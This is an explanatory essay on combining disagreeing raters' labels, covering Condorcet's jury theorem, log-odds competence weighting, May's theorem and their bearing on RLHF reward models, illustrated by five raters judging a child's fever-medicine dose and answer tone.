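# Weighting Raters by Competence and the Claim to an Equal Say

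## Two ways to read a rater's label

When several people judge the same thing and disagree, someone has to combine their answers into one. Courts do this with jurors, hospitals with doctors who read the same scan, and AI companies with the people they pay to compare their systems' outputs. A rater is any person or model that gives such an answer, and a label is one rater's answer on one item. The simplest method counts every label equally. Another gives more weight to raters who are more often right, and mathematical work going back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, shows when this makes a group more accurate. Whether raters should have unequal weights also depends on whether their labels estimate a fact or state what each rater wants.

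Five raters, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, compare two answers, A and B, that an AI system gave to a parent who asked how much of a fever medicine a small child can have. The answers give different doses, and exactly one is correct. The raters first say which answer has the right dose. Ana, Ben and Chloe pick A, while Dev and Eva pick B. Then they say which answer has the more pleasant tone, and they happen to split the same way. If A is recorded as +1 and B as -1, both sets of labels are +1, +1, +1, -1, -1.

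On the *epistemic reading*, labels are fallible estimates of a fact that is the same for every rater. The dose question calls for this reading. One answer has the right dose whatever the five raters think, so at least one of them is wrong, and any evidence about who is wrong is useful. If Eva turns out to be a pharmacist, that is a reason to reconsider B.

On the *taste reading*, labels express what each rater wants or values, and there is no common right answer. Ana, Ben and Chloe like a brisk answer, Dev and Eva like a warm one, and none of them is mistaken. Eva's years in a pharmacy are no reason to give her preference for warmth more weight than Ana's for briskness. Competence, the probability $p$ that a rater's label is correct, makes sense only where there is a correct answer. Eva may be right about doses nine times in ten, but her preference in tone can't be right or wrong, so it has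 no $p$.

The distinction is old in the theory of voting. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls the search for the answer most likely to be true "rationalist" and the search for a fair compromise between differing values "relativist". His rationalist examples are cases where people share a goal but disagree about the means, such as central bankers who all want long-run growth but can't agree on whether to raise interest rates. Many questions are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. A rater told only to pick the "better" of two answers faces much the same ambiguity.

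### The jury theorem

The basic result for the epistemic reading is the theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out its assumptions:

1. There are two options, and one of them is correct.
2. Before anyone votes, either option is as likely as the other to be the correct one.
3. All raters have the same competence $p$.
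4. Their choices are independent, so that a mistake by Ana makes a mistake by Ben neither more nor less likely.
5. The group goes with the majority.

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties). If $p$ is below one half, the probability falls towards zero, and if $p$ is exactly one half, it stays at one half.

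Suppose each of the five raters picks the right dose 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five to be right, so

$$P_5 = 10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three raters, 68.3% with five and 71.0% with seven, according to Shapley and Grofman (1984) in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Accuracy rises faster with better raters. When each is right 80% of the time, three reach 89.6% and thirteen reach 99.3%. The labels behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the wrong side is less likely to come up more than half the time.

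Those percentages describe the group before anyone has seen the labels. Once the labels are in, the size of the majority matters too. Young works through a vote of 55 to 45 among a hundred people who are each right 60% of the time. If the majority is right, 55 people judged correctly; if it is wrong, only 45 did. Dividing the probability of such a vote in the first case by its probability in the second gives $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, where the exponent is the ten-vote margin. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. For the fever medicine the margin is one vote, so the ratio is only 1.5 and the chance that A has the right dose is 60%, the same as if a single rater had chosen A.

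Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all looked up the dose in the same out-of-date leaflet, they will all be wrong, and their three labels will carry little more information than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions, such as noise or heat, as common causes that usually push people's errors in the same direction. For this reason it treats the theorem's conclusion that large crowds are nearly infallible as untenable, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better, given suitable assumptions about their members' competence.

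### Rules for combining labels

Condorcet's theorem concerns *simple majority*, under which every label counts once and the more common one wins. Under *weighted majority*, each rater $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the outcome is the sign of the weighted sum of the labels $x_i$:

$$\text{outcome} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big).$$

If everyone has a weight of 1, the sum for the five raters is +1 and answer A wins. If Eva's weight rises to 3 and the others stay at 1, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 - 1 - 3 = -1, so B wins. Eva can still lose at this weight, because the other four would beat her by 4 to 3 if they all picked A. With a weight of 5 she can't lose, which makes her a *dictator*, a rater whose label settles the outcome whatever the others say. Under the *expert rule*, the group goes with its most competent member and ignores everyone else, so that member is a dictator by design.

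A rule gives raters an *equal say* if swapping two raters' labels never changes the outcome. Voting theorists call this anonymity, because the result depends on the number of labels of each kind and not on who gave them. Simple majority meets this condition. If Ana and Eva trade labels, the count is still three to two for A. The rule fails the condition if Eva's label has a weight of 3, because the same trade moves that weight from B to A and A wins instead of B.

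Unequal weights do not always mean an unequal say, though. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of three with competences of 65%, 60% and 70%. When errors are independent, the weights that maximize the group's accuracy are the logarithms of each member's odds of being right. These are about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.37, so any two members can outvote the third.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. The paragraph should read as follows.*

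Unequal weights do not always mean an unequal say, though. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of three with competences of 65%, 60% and 70%. When errors are independent, the group is most accurate if each member's vote is weighted by the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. In base 10, these weights are about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.37. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the weighted rule always gives the same result as a simple majority. If the first member's competence is 55% instead, her weight drops to 0.09. The third member then outweighs the other two together, and the most accurate rule lets him decide alone. He is right 70% of the time, while a simple majority of the three would be right 67.3% of the time.

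### Dictators and correct opinions

In the best-known theorem about voting, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that there be no dictator. But Arrow was writing about preferences, and his condition protects people from having one person's wants stand in for everyone's. The jury tradition, as Shapley and Grofman present it, is instead about how likely the group is to pick the better option. If all five raters want the child to get the right dose, following the one who knows it does not appear to frustrate anyone's wishes.

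The economist Duncan Black, whose *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958) revived interest in Condorcet's work, doubted that the jury approach could apply to elections. When a judge finds a defendant guilty, Black argued, we can at least conceive of a test that would show whether the judge was right. We can't conceive of such a test for a vote that expresses a preference, so the probability that a voter's opinion is "correct" has no definite meaning. This seems right for the tone question, on which Eva has no competence, high or low, to measure.

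Shapley and Grofman answer this kind of objection by proposing that, even where no option is correct in itself, the correct choice can be defined as the one that a majority of an unlimited population would make. Applied to tone, the question becomes which answer most users would like better, and raters can be wrong about that. But the raters were asked which answer they themselves like better. If 70% of users prefer a warm tone, a rater who honestly reports that she prefers brisk answers now counts as mistaken. Shapley and Grofman themselves exclude cases where differing preferences prevent agreement on the criteria of choice. They also note that many apparent disagreements about ends are really disagreements about consequences.

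The epistemic reading also doesn't need facts as objective as the correct dose of a drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided it exists before the vote and does not depend on the outcome. A company's written policy on what counts as a polite answer might meet that condition. Raters would then be estimating whether an answer complies with the policy, whatever they thought of it.

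### From labels to a reward model

AI developers use such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a model that scores an AI system's outputs and then guides the system's further training, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard procedure that Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe, raters see pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick one from each pair. The reward model assigns each response a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula links scores to labels:

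$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. If the five labels on the fever answers were the only data, the best fit would put A ahead by $\log(3/2)$, about 0.41, which reproduces the three-to-two split.

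The score $r$ has no index for the rater, so it is the same for everyone. That is reasonable for the dose, where the two dissenting labels are noise around a single fact. For tone, a lead of 0.41 describes none of the five people, and further training on that score would push the system towards brisk answers even for Dev and Eva. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on predicting scores for new outputs, which makes sense if raters do not meaningfully disagree. They note that it has given little attention to how to combine raters' preferences when they do. A developer can easily add weights. Counting each of Eva's comparisons three times changes the tally to four to three for B, and the fitted scores then favour B as well.

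When raters are equally competent, both readings lead to much the same rule. Young shows that the ranking most likely to be true under Condorcet's assumptions is also the median of the rankings people submit, and so a natural compromise between them. With two options, both come down to simple majority, which Kenneth May's 1952 theorem derives from equal say and a few further conditions. When competences differ, the two readings support different rules. Ignoring Eva's training when the question is the dose throws away information that could protect a child. But if she gets the same extra weight when the question is tone, her liking for warmth can defeat three people who like something else and are not wrong about anything. Why is a rule that is best under one reading objectionable under the other, when the labels and the arithmetic are the same?

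## The case for weighting raters by competence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all raters are equally competent, so it gives no guidance on how much more Eva's label should count if she knows more about doses than Ana does. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the answer in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman reached it independently. A rater who is right with probability $p$ should have the weight

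$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the logarithm of her odds of being right. This *log-odds weight* is zero for a rater who does no better than a coin toss. In natural logarithms it is about 0.41 at a competence of 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. After Shapley had proved the theorem, he and Grofman learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics, in work that had nothing to do with group decisions.

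### Deriving the weights from Bayes' theorem

Suppose that Dev and Eva are each right about doses 90% of the time, and Ana, Ben and Chloe 60% of the time. As before, Ana, Ben and Chloe pick answer A, while Dev and Eva pick B. If A has the right dose, the three weaker raters were right and the two stronger ones were wrong. If B has it, the reverse happened. When errors are independent, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the individual probabilities:

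$$P(\text{labels} \mid A \text{ correct}) = (0.6)^3(0.1)^2 = 0.00216,$$

$$P(\text{labels} \mid B \text{ correct}) = (0.4)^3(0.9)^2 = 0.05184.$$

These labels are 24 times as probable if B is correct as they are if A is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the odds are now 24 to 1 for B, a probability of 96%, although a simple majority vote would have picked A.

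Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, give the general proof, which follows the same steps:

1. Divide the probability of the labels if A is correct by their probability if B is correct. Each rater who chose A contributes the factor $p_i/(1-p_i)$, which is her odds of being right. Each rater who chose B contributes the reciprocal, $(1-p_i)/p_i$.

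2. Multiply by the prior odds of A, meaning the odds before anyone gave a label:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i \text{ chose } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \prod_{i \text{ chose } B} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

3. Take logarithms. Products become sums, and reciprocals become minus signs. Since $x_i$ is +1 for a rater who chose A and -1 for a rater who chose B, the result is

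$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

4. If the prior odds are even, the first term on the right is zero. A is then more likely to be correct exactly when the weighted sum is positive, so the best choice is the sign of that sum.

For the fever answers, the sum is 3 × 0.405 - 2 × 2.197, or about -3.18, which is negative, so B wins. The size of the sum also determines how confident to be in B, because $e^{3.18}$ is about 24, matching the odds of 24 to 1.

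No other rule can be more accurate. Five raters can produce 32 patterns of labels, and a rule is a list of which answer to choose for each pattern. The rule's accuracy is the sum, over all the patterns, of the probability that the pattern occurs and the listed answer is right. Choosing the more probable answer for each pattern makes every term in that sum as large as possible. The theorem therefore covers every possible rule, including strange ones such as following Eva unless Ana and Chloe agree. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that the theorem follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics on choosing between two hypotheses. Machine-learning researchers call the same rule naive Bayes.

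The proof can multiply the probabilities only because it assumes the raters are independent. If Dev copied Eva, their two labels would provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds for B would drop from 24 to about 2.7. Correlated errors of this kind are a main reason for preferring equal weights on grounds of accuracy. The threshold is zero because the proof assumes an even prior and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The proof also assumes the raters' competences are known, although in practice someone has to estimate them.

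A less obvious assumption is that a rater is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, which is why one number per rater is enough. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, drop this assumption and describe each rater with two numbers, as doctors do with a diagnostic test. Sensitivity $\psi$ is the probability of a positive label when the truth is positive, and specificity $\eta$ is the probability of a negative label when the truth is negative. A positive label then adds $\log(\psi/(1-\eta))$ to the sum, and a negative label adds $\log((1-\psi)/\eta)$.

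A rater who checks answers for dangerous advice might flag half of the dangerous ones but only 1% of the safe ones. Her flag would multiply the odds that an answer is dangerous by 50, while her pass would only cut those odds by about half. A single weight could not describe her, because her flags are much stronger evidence than her passes.

### What the weights add in a group of five

The competences of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% come from an example by Shapley and Grofman. According to Grofman and colleagues, this example led Shapley to look for the theorem. The group is right 90.0% of the time if it follows Eva alone, 87.7% under simple majority and 92.7% under the best weighted majority. Three people who are each right only 60% of the time can improve on someone who is right 90% of the time, which seems odd but takes only a short calculation to show.

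Dev and Eva are both right in 81% of cases, exactly one of them is right in 18%, and both are wrong in 1%. Their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the 1.22 that Ana, Ben and Chloe have together, so the group follows Dev and Eva whenever they agree. When they disagree, their weights cancel and the other three break the tie by majority. Three raters at 60% are right 64.8% of the time, so the accuracy is

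$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.648 \approx 0.927.$$

Eva and Dev disagree in 18% of cases, and each is then equally likely to be right. Following Eva alone therefore gives the right answer in half of those cases, for an overall accuracy of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The 2.7 percentage points that the three weaker raters add come entirely from these disagreements.

Simple majority handles the ties just as well, but it lets Ana, Ben and Chloe defeat Dev and Eva when the three all agree against them:

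$$0.81 \times 0.936 + 0.18 \times 0.648 + 0.01 \times 0.216 \approx 0.877.$$

In 5.2% of cases, Dev and Eva are right but the other three are all wrong, so the majority picks the wrong answer. In only 0.2% of cases are Dev and Eva both wrong and the other three all right. The difference, about five percentage points, is all the accuracy this group loses by weighting its raters equally.

Shapley and Grofman give the weights as 0.9542 for the stronger members and 0.1761 for the weaker ones, and describe them as logarithms to the base $e$. They are base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithms are 2.197 and 0.405. The error does not matter, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that such scaling leaves a weighted majority rule unchanged.

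Weights in different proportions can give the same rule. For this group, Shapley and Grofman list several such sets, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9), (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15), the last of which gives two equally good raters quite different weights. The rule is the same because the same combinations of raters outweigh the rest under every set. A developer who gets the weights somewhat wrong may therefore still get the best rule. But the log-odds weights are the only ones, apart from a constant factor, that a group can assign to each person separately and still be sure of the best rule in every group that person joins.

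### Weight and influence

Eva's log-odds weight is 2.20 whoever else is in the group. In the proof, each rater contributes a single factor to the odds, and that factor depends only on how often she is right. Shapley and Grofman call this result quite counterintuitive, and one might at first expect a good rater to deserve more weight among poor raters than among excellent ones. Grofman and colleagues compare the result to the fact that the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final probability. Eva's label multiplies the odds by nine whether it comes before or after the others.

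Eva's influence on the outcome depends on who else is in the group, even when her weight and competence stay the same. In a group with only Ana, Ben and Chloe, she is a dictator who settles every case, because her odds of 9 exceed the 3.375 that the other three reach together when they agree. In the full group of five, Dev can cancel her out. If she and Dev instead join a paediatrician who is right 99% of the time, neither has any influence, because the paediatrician's odds of 99 exceed the 9 × 9 = 81 that the two of them reach when they agree. Game theorists call a member who can never change the outcome a dummy.

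A rater with a positive weight may also have no influence in a group without a dictator. If three raters are right 90% of the time and a fourth is right 60% of the time, the first three always produce a margin of at least 2.20, which the fourth's weight of 0.41 can't overturn. Nitzan and Paroush derive a general test for how many of the least skilled members a group can leave out without losing accuracy. The test is useful to a company that pays for each label, though an extra rater never lowers accuracy if the group knows her competence and uses the right weights.

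Under simple majority, adding raters can reduce accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time does better alone than with two 55% raters who have equal votes, since the three together are right only 74.8% of the time. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that adding two raters to a simple-majority group of odd size improves its accuracy if their combined log-odds weights exceed the weight of its best existing member. For example, if everyone in such a group is at 70%, adding raters at 65% and 60% improves its accuracy whatever its size, even though they lower its average competence.

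### Unequal priors and unequal costs

The two answers may not be equally likely at the start, and one mistake may be worse than the other. Nitzan and Paroush handle both complications by adding two constants to the weighted sum:

$$\text{outcome} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{B_A}{B_B}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prior probability that A is correct, $B_A$ is the benefit of choosing A rather than B when A is correct, and $B_B$ is the benefit of choosing B rather than A when B is correct. These quantities change the threshold but not the raters' weights.

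Suppose answer A gives the larger dose. Wrongly choosing A leads to an overdose, while wrongly choosing B leaves the child with a fever for longer. If the overdose is ten times as bad, the last term is log(1/10), or -2.30. If Eva were the only rater and picked A, her weight of 2.20 would not quite be enough, and the choice should still be B. Justifying A would take both Eva and one of the weaker raters. The same reasoning applies to criminal juries, where, as Nitzan and Paroush observe, people may think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

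When all raters are equally good, moving the threshold creates a qualified majority rule, under which one option needs more than a bare majority of the labels. If raters are right 60% of the time and wrongly choosing A is again ten times as bad as wrongly choosing B, A needs a lead of six labels. Among a hundred raters, a vote of 53 to 47 is enough. Among five, even a unanimous vote for A is not, because it raises the odds only to 7.6. The theorem does not directly support the common practice of requiring a fixed share, such as two thirds, because the required lead does not grow with the group.

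A strong prior can make asking raters pointless. If answer A comes from a system that has been right in four out of five earlier comparisons of this kind, the prior odds in favor of A are 4. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all chose B, their combined odds of 3.375 would not be enough to overturn that prior. Nitzan and Paroush conclude more generally that a decision maker should do without advisers whose combined weight is smaller than the constants.

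### Raters who are usually wrong

If a rater is right less than half the time, her odds are below one and her weight is negative. A rater at 10% has a weight of -2.20, the opposite of Eva's. When she chooses A, the group should count this as evidence for B, and her label is as useful as that of someone who is right 90% of the time. The proof does not require $p$ to be above one half, and Berend and Kontorovich allow any competence strictly between zero and one. A rater at exactly 50% is the least useful, because her label is not evidence for either answer.

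Grofman and colleagues describe a three-member group in which weighting by competence matters a great deal. Two members are right 80% of the time, and the third is always wrong. When exactly two members agree, they are right 67% of the time. When all three agree, they are always wrong. A larger majority is therefore worse evidence than a smaller one, which can't happen if every member is right more than half the time. Simple majority is right 64% of the time, but the group would always be right if it did the opposite of what the third member recommends.

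Some methods for combining labels don't use this possibility. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), a machine-learning paper on choosing committees of experts, contrasts the log-odds rule with its own narrower class of rules, which select sub-committees. In one example, two experts have competences of 60% and 10%. A committee of the better expert alone is right 60% of the time, while the log-odds rule reverses the worse expert's answer and is right 90% of the time.

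In a labelling project, such a low score on a factual question probably has a mundane cause, such as a rater misreading the scale and marking the worse answer instead of the better one. In that case, reversing her labels recovers what she meant. Reversing the labels of a rater whose measured competence is 45% on a few dozen test questions would be much riskier, since her true competence may well be above 50%.

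### When the best rater should decide alone

The expert rule is the best rule when the most competent rater's weight is larger than all the other weights combined. With even priors, equal costs and everyone else above one half, this means that

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} > \prod_{i \geq 2} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where rater 1 is the most competent. In words, her odds of being right must exceed the product of everyone else's. Only one pattern of labels has to be checked, the one in which all the others unite against her. If she is still more likely to be right in that case, no weaker opposition can justify overruling her.

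This explains why the best rule for Shapley and Grofman's group of three changes when its first member improves. At competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, the members' odds of being right are about 1.22, 1.5 and 2.33. The product of the first two is 1.83, which is less than 2.33, so the best rule lets the third member decide alone. If the first member's competence rises to 65%, her odds become 1.86 and the product becomes 2.79, which exceeds 2.33. Simple majority is then right 71.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the best member alone.

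The best rule changes abruptly as the first member's competence, $p_1$, rises, but accuracy changes gradually. With the other two members fixed at 60% and 70%, simple majority is right with probability $0.42 + 0.46\,p_1$. This equals 70%, the accuracy of following the 70% member alone, when $p_1$ is about 60.9%. Under the best rule, the first member's label has no effect just below that point and as much effect as anyone's just above it, but the two rules are equally accurate at the point itself. An employer who is unsure which side of 60.9% she falls on therefore loses little accuracy by choosing the wrong rule.

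A very good rater can outweigh many weaker ones. If she is right 99% of the time, her odds of being right are 99 to 1. Eleven independent raters who are each right 60% of the time and all agree against her have combined odds of $1.5^{11}$, or about 86.5 to 1, so she is still slightly more likely to be right. A twelfth raises their odds to about 129.7 to 1, and the group should then go with them, with a 57% chance of being right. But twelve such raters will hardly ever all agree against her, so overruling her in that one case makes the group right about five more times in a million decisions than always following her would.

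### How often each rule is best

Someone who runs a labelling project may know how the raters rank in competence but not their exact competences. She could then choose a rule based on rank, such as following the best rater or taking a majority of the top three. According to *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008), if five raters all have competences of at least one half, any set of weights is equivalent to one of only seven weighted majority rules. The number of rules rises to 21 for six raters and 172,958 for nine.

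Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, report how often each of the seven rules is best when competences are drawn at random. Nitzan and Paroush obtained one set of figures by simulation, assuming that every competence from 50% to 100% is equally likely. The other set assumes that log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, in which small weights are common and large ones increasingly rare. Both sets assume that the raters' competences are independent of each other.

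| Weights, from best rater to worst | How the rule works | Best rule, uniform competences | Best rule, exponential log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The best rater decides (expert rule) | 19.9% | 31.2% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The best rater loses only if all four others unite | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | The best rater loses only if the next three unite | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | The best rater loses if the next two unite with at least one other | 19.4% | 15.7% |
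| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The best two decide if they agree; the others break ties | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | The best three decide by majority | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | All five decide by majority (simple majority) | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Simple majority comes last under both assumptions. The gap is smaller with three raters. If competences are uniform, the expert rule is best in 67.5% of these groups and simple majority in 32.5%. If log-odds are exponential, the figures are 75% and 25%. In larger groups, neither rule is often best. Under the exponential assumption, the expert rule is best with probability $n/2^{n-1}$ in a group of $n$. For nine raters, this is 3.5%, while simple majority is best in fewer than two groups in a million.

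Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, show that these figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution. If log-odds are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the expert rule is best with probability $1/(n-1)!$, which is about 4% for five raters. Under other distributions, its chance of being best can shrink arbitrarily fast as the group grows, or approach 100%. Simple majority's chance of being best always falls at least exponentially with the size of the group, provided that competences vary at all.

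They also warn that a rule that is best more often is not necessarily better overall. To be best for a group, a rule has to produce the answer more likely to be right for every pattern of labels, however rare. In a group of eleven, simple majority fails this test if it goes wrong in just one pattern, such as the five strongest raters opposing the six weakest. Consider five raters who are right 70%, 65%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. Simple majority is not the best rule for them, because when the top two disagree with the other three, the top two are more likely to be right. Yet simple majority is right 73.4% of the time, and the best rule is right 74.0% of the time. A table of how often each rule is best counts this group as a failure for simple majority, although the loss is only about half a percentage point.

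Taking a majority of the top three raters can be less accurate than either following the best rater or counting everyone equally. Berend and colleagues prove that majorities of different numbers of top-ranked raters can come in any order of accuracy, depending on the raters' competences. With one rater at 85% and four at 70%, following the best is right 85.0% of the time, a majority of the top three 84.7%, and a majority of all five 87.7%. By contrast, when a rule includes everyone but gives the best rater extra weight, accuracy never rises as that weight moves further from its most accurate value in either direction. In the same group, a weight of 3 for the best rater and 1 for each of the others is right 87.9% of the time.

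### How quickly errors disappear

For a large group, adding up the probabilities of all possible patterns becomes laborious. Berend and Kontorovich therefore give limits on the error of the log-odds rule that require only a simple sum, which they call the committee potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the group knows its members' competences, and errors are independent and the prior even, the probability of a wrong decision is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. It is also at least

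$$\frac{3}{4\left[1+\exp\left(2\Phi+4\sqrt{\Phi}\right)\right]}.$$

The error is therefore small if and only if $\Phi$ is large. A rater at 50% contributes nothing to $\Phi$, and every other rater contributes a positive amount, including those below 50%, because their labels can be reversed. A rater at 90% contributes 0.879, almost 22 times the 0.041 from a rater at 60%. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, $\Phi$ has to reach 9.21, which takes 11 raters at 90% or 228 at 60%. One person's contribution is unbounded, so a single rater whose competence is close enough to 100% can bring the limit on the error as low as one likes.

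For small groups these limits are very loose. In the group of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, $\Phi$ is about 1.88, so the error must lie between 0.007% and 39%. The actual error is 7.3%. Kontorovich and Avital, building on other researchers' improvements, give formulas that narrow the range for this group to between 3.4% and 16.9%. They also extend the limits to unequal priors and to raters whose reliability depends on which answer is correct. The original bound is more useful for planning, because it shows the extent to which better raters can substitute for more raters.

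### The charge of dictatorship

Nitzan and Paroush describe simple majority as democratic and the expert rule as elitist. Someone familiar with Arrow's theorem may object to the log-odds rule outright because it can make one person a dictator. In a group with competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, the labels of the two less competent members never affect the result.

Defenders of the rule can reply that its derivation assumes a common aim. The abstract of *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* describes individuals with "identical objectives" who differ only in their ability to find the right course of action. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan state that one of the two options is correct and therefore better for every voter. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984), the members have no conflict of interest and may disagree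 only about means. If a person whose label loses wanted the same thing as the others, the rule has overruled her estimate without overruling her wishes.

Suppose the three members choose a rule before they see the question. The third member is right more often than a majority of the three, and all of them want the right answer. They should therefore all prefer to follow the third member, even though the other two give up their influence by doing so. This holds even if their stakes differ. If the first member gains ten times as much from a right answer as the others do, she has ten times as much reason to want the more accurate rule. The third member holds this position by unanimous consent and would lose it if a better rater joined, unlike Arrow's dictator, who can impose an outcome that everyone else dislikes.

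People with a common aim might in effect adopt the expert rule even when the official rule is one person, one vote. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* shows that if a group of three has to use simple majority, and the best member's odds exceed the product of the other two members' odds, the group does better when those two copy her vote than when they vote as they think. With competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, copying raises accuracy from 67.3% to 70%. But copying helps only by making up for a bad voting rule. The same paper proves that when a group is free to use log-odds weights, no such pattern of copying can beat independent votes. If Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all copied Eva, the group would be right 90% of the time instead of 92.7%.

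The reply is convincing as long as the raters really do share an aim, which means agreeing both that the child should get the right dose and on how bad each mistake would be compared with the other. Suppose the weighted labels put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the larger dose. Ana, who thinks an overdose would be ten times as bad as a longer fever, should want the smaller dose, while Ben, who thinks it would be five times as bad, should want the larger one. They can disagree even if they accept the same evidence and the same estimate of Eva's competence. Nitzan and Paroush avoid this problem by having a single decision maker consult the experts and judge how bad each mistake would be. Eva's record with doses is a reason to trust her about which dose is correct, but not a reason to give her more say over how much risk to accept.

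The defenders of weighting have a strong case when the raters agree on how bad each error would be and disagree only about the dose. Equal votes for the five raters would raise the share of wrong choices from 7.3% to 12.3%. Ana, Ben and Chloe would have more influence, but the group would choose the wrong dose more often, which none of them wants.

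## The case for equal say when labels express tastes

Suppose the five raters now rate the tone of the answers instead of the dose, and a developer keeps the weights they earned on doses, 2.20 each for Dev and Eva and 0.41 each for the others. If Dev and Eva prefer a warm tone and the other three prefer a brisk one, the warm tone wins. No one is mistaken about tone, so the only way to judge the rule is by how it treats five people who want different things.

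### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. In his setting, each rater can pick A, pick B or abstain, and the result can be A, B or a tie.

1. *A result for every pattern.* Whatever labels the raters give, the rule produces exactly one result. No combination of tastes is off limits.
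2. *Equal say.* Eva's liking for warmth counts as much as Ana's liking for briskness.
3. *Neutrality.* If every rater switches to the other answer, the result switches too. Neither answer gets a head start for being listed first or for matching the way the system already talks.
4. *Positive responsiveness.* If A is winning or tied, and one rater moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins. One person's change of mind is enough to break a tie.

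In the proof, equal say means that only the number of labels on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every label leaves the count unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, so it must be a tie. Suppose instead that A leads by three to two. If one of A's supporters had abstained, the count would have been two to two and the result a tie, so by positive responsiveness her support makes A win. Adding supporters one at a time shows that A also wins with larger leads.

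Dropping any one condition allows other rules. For raters who are right more than half the time, the log-odds rule meets every condition except equal say. A company that keeps its system's current tone unless four out of five raters want a change gives up neutrality. If it instead declares a tie unless four out of five agree, it treats both tones alike but gives up positive responsiveness.

On a question of fact, we have reason to give up equal say if some raters are more competent than others, and to give up neutrality if one kind of error is worse than another. Neither reason applies to questions of tone. But May assumes equal say, so we can't use his theorem to persuade someone who doubts that Dev and Ana should have the same influence.

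### The best average chance of getting one's way

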